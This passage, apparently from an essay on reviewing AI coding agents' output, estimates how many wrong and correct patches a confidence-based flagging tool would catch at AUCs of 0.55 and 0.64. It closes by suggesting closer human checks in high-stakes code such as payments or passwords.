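Showing fewer warnings might keep them noticeable, but they would then need to appear at the right moments. Suppose a tool flagged the half of an agent's patches with the lowest confidence scores, and those scores followed bell curves of equal width. With the AUC of 0.55 from Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary review, it would flag roughly 52% of the wrong patches and 45% of the correct ones. With the AUC of 0.64 from the bug hunt, it would flag about 55% of the wrong patches and 35% of the correct ones. Until confidence scores improve, a tool could instead prompt developers to check more closely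 where a mistake would do the most harm, such as in code that handles payments or passwords.
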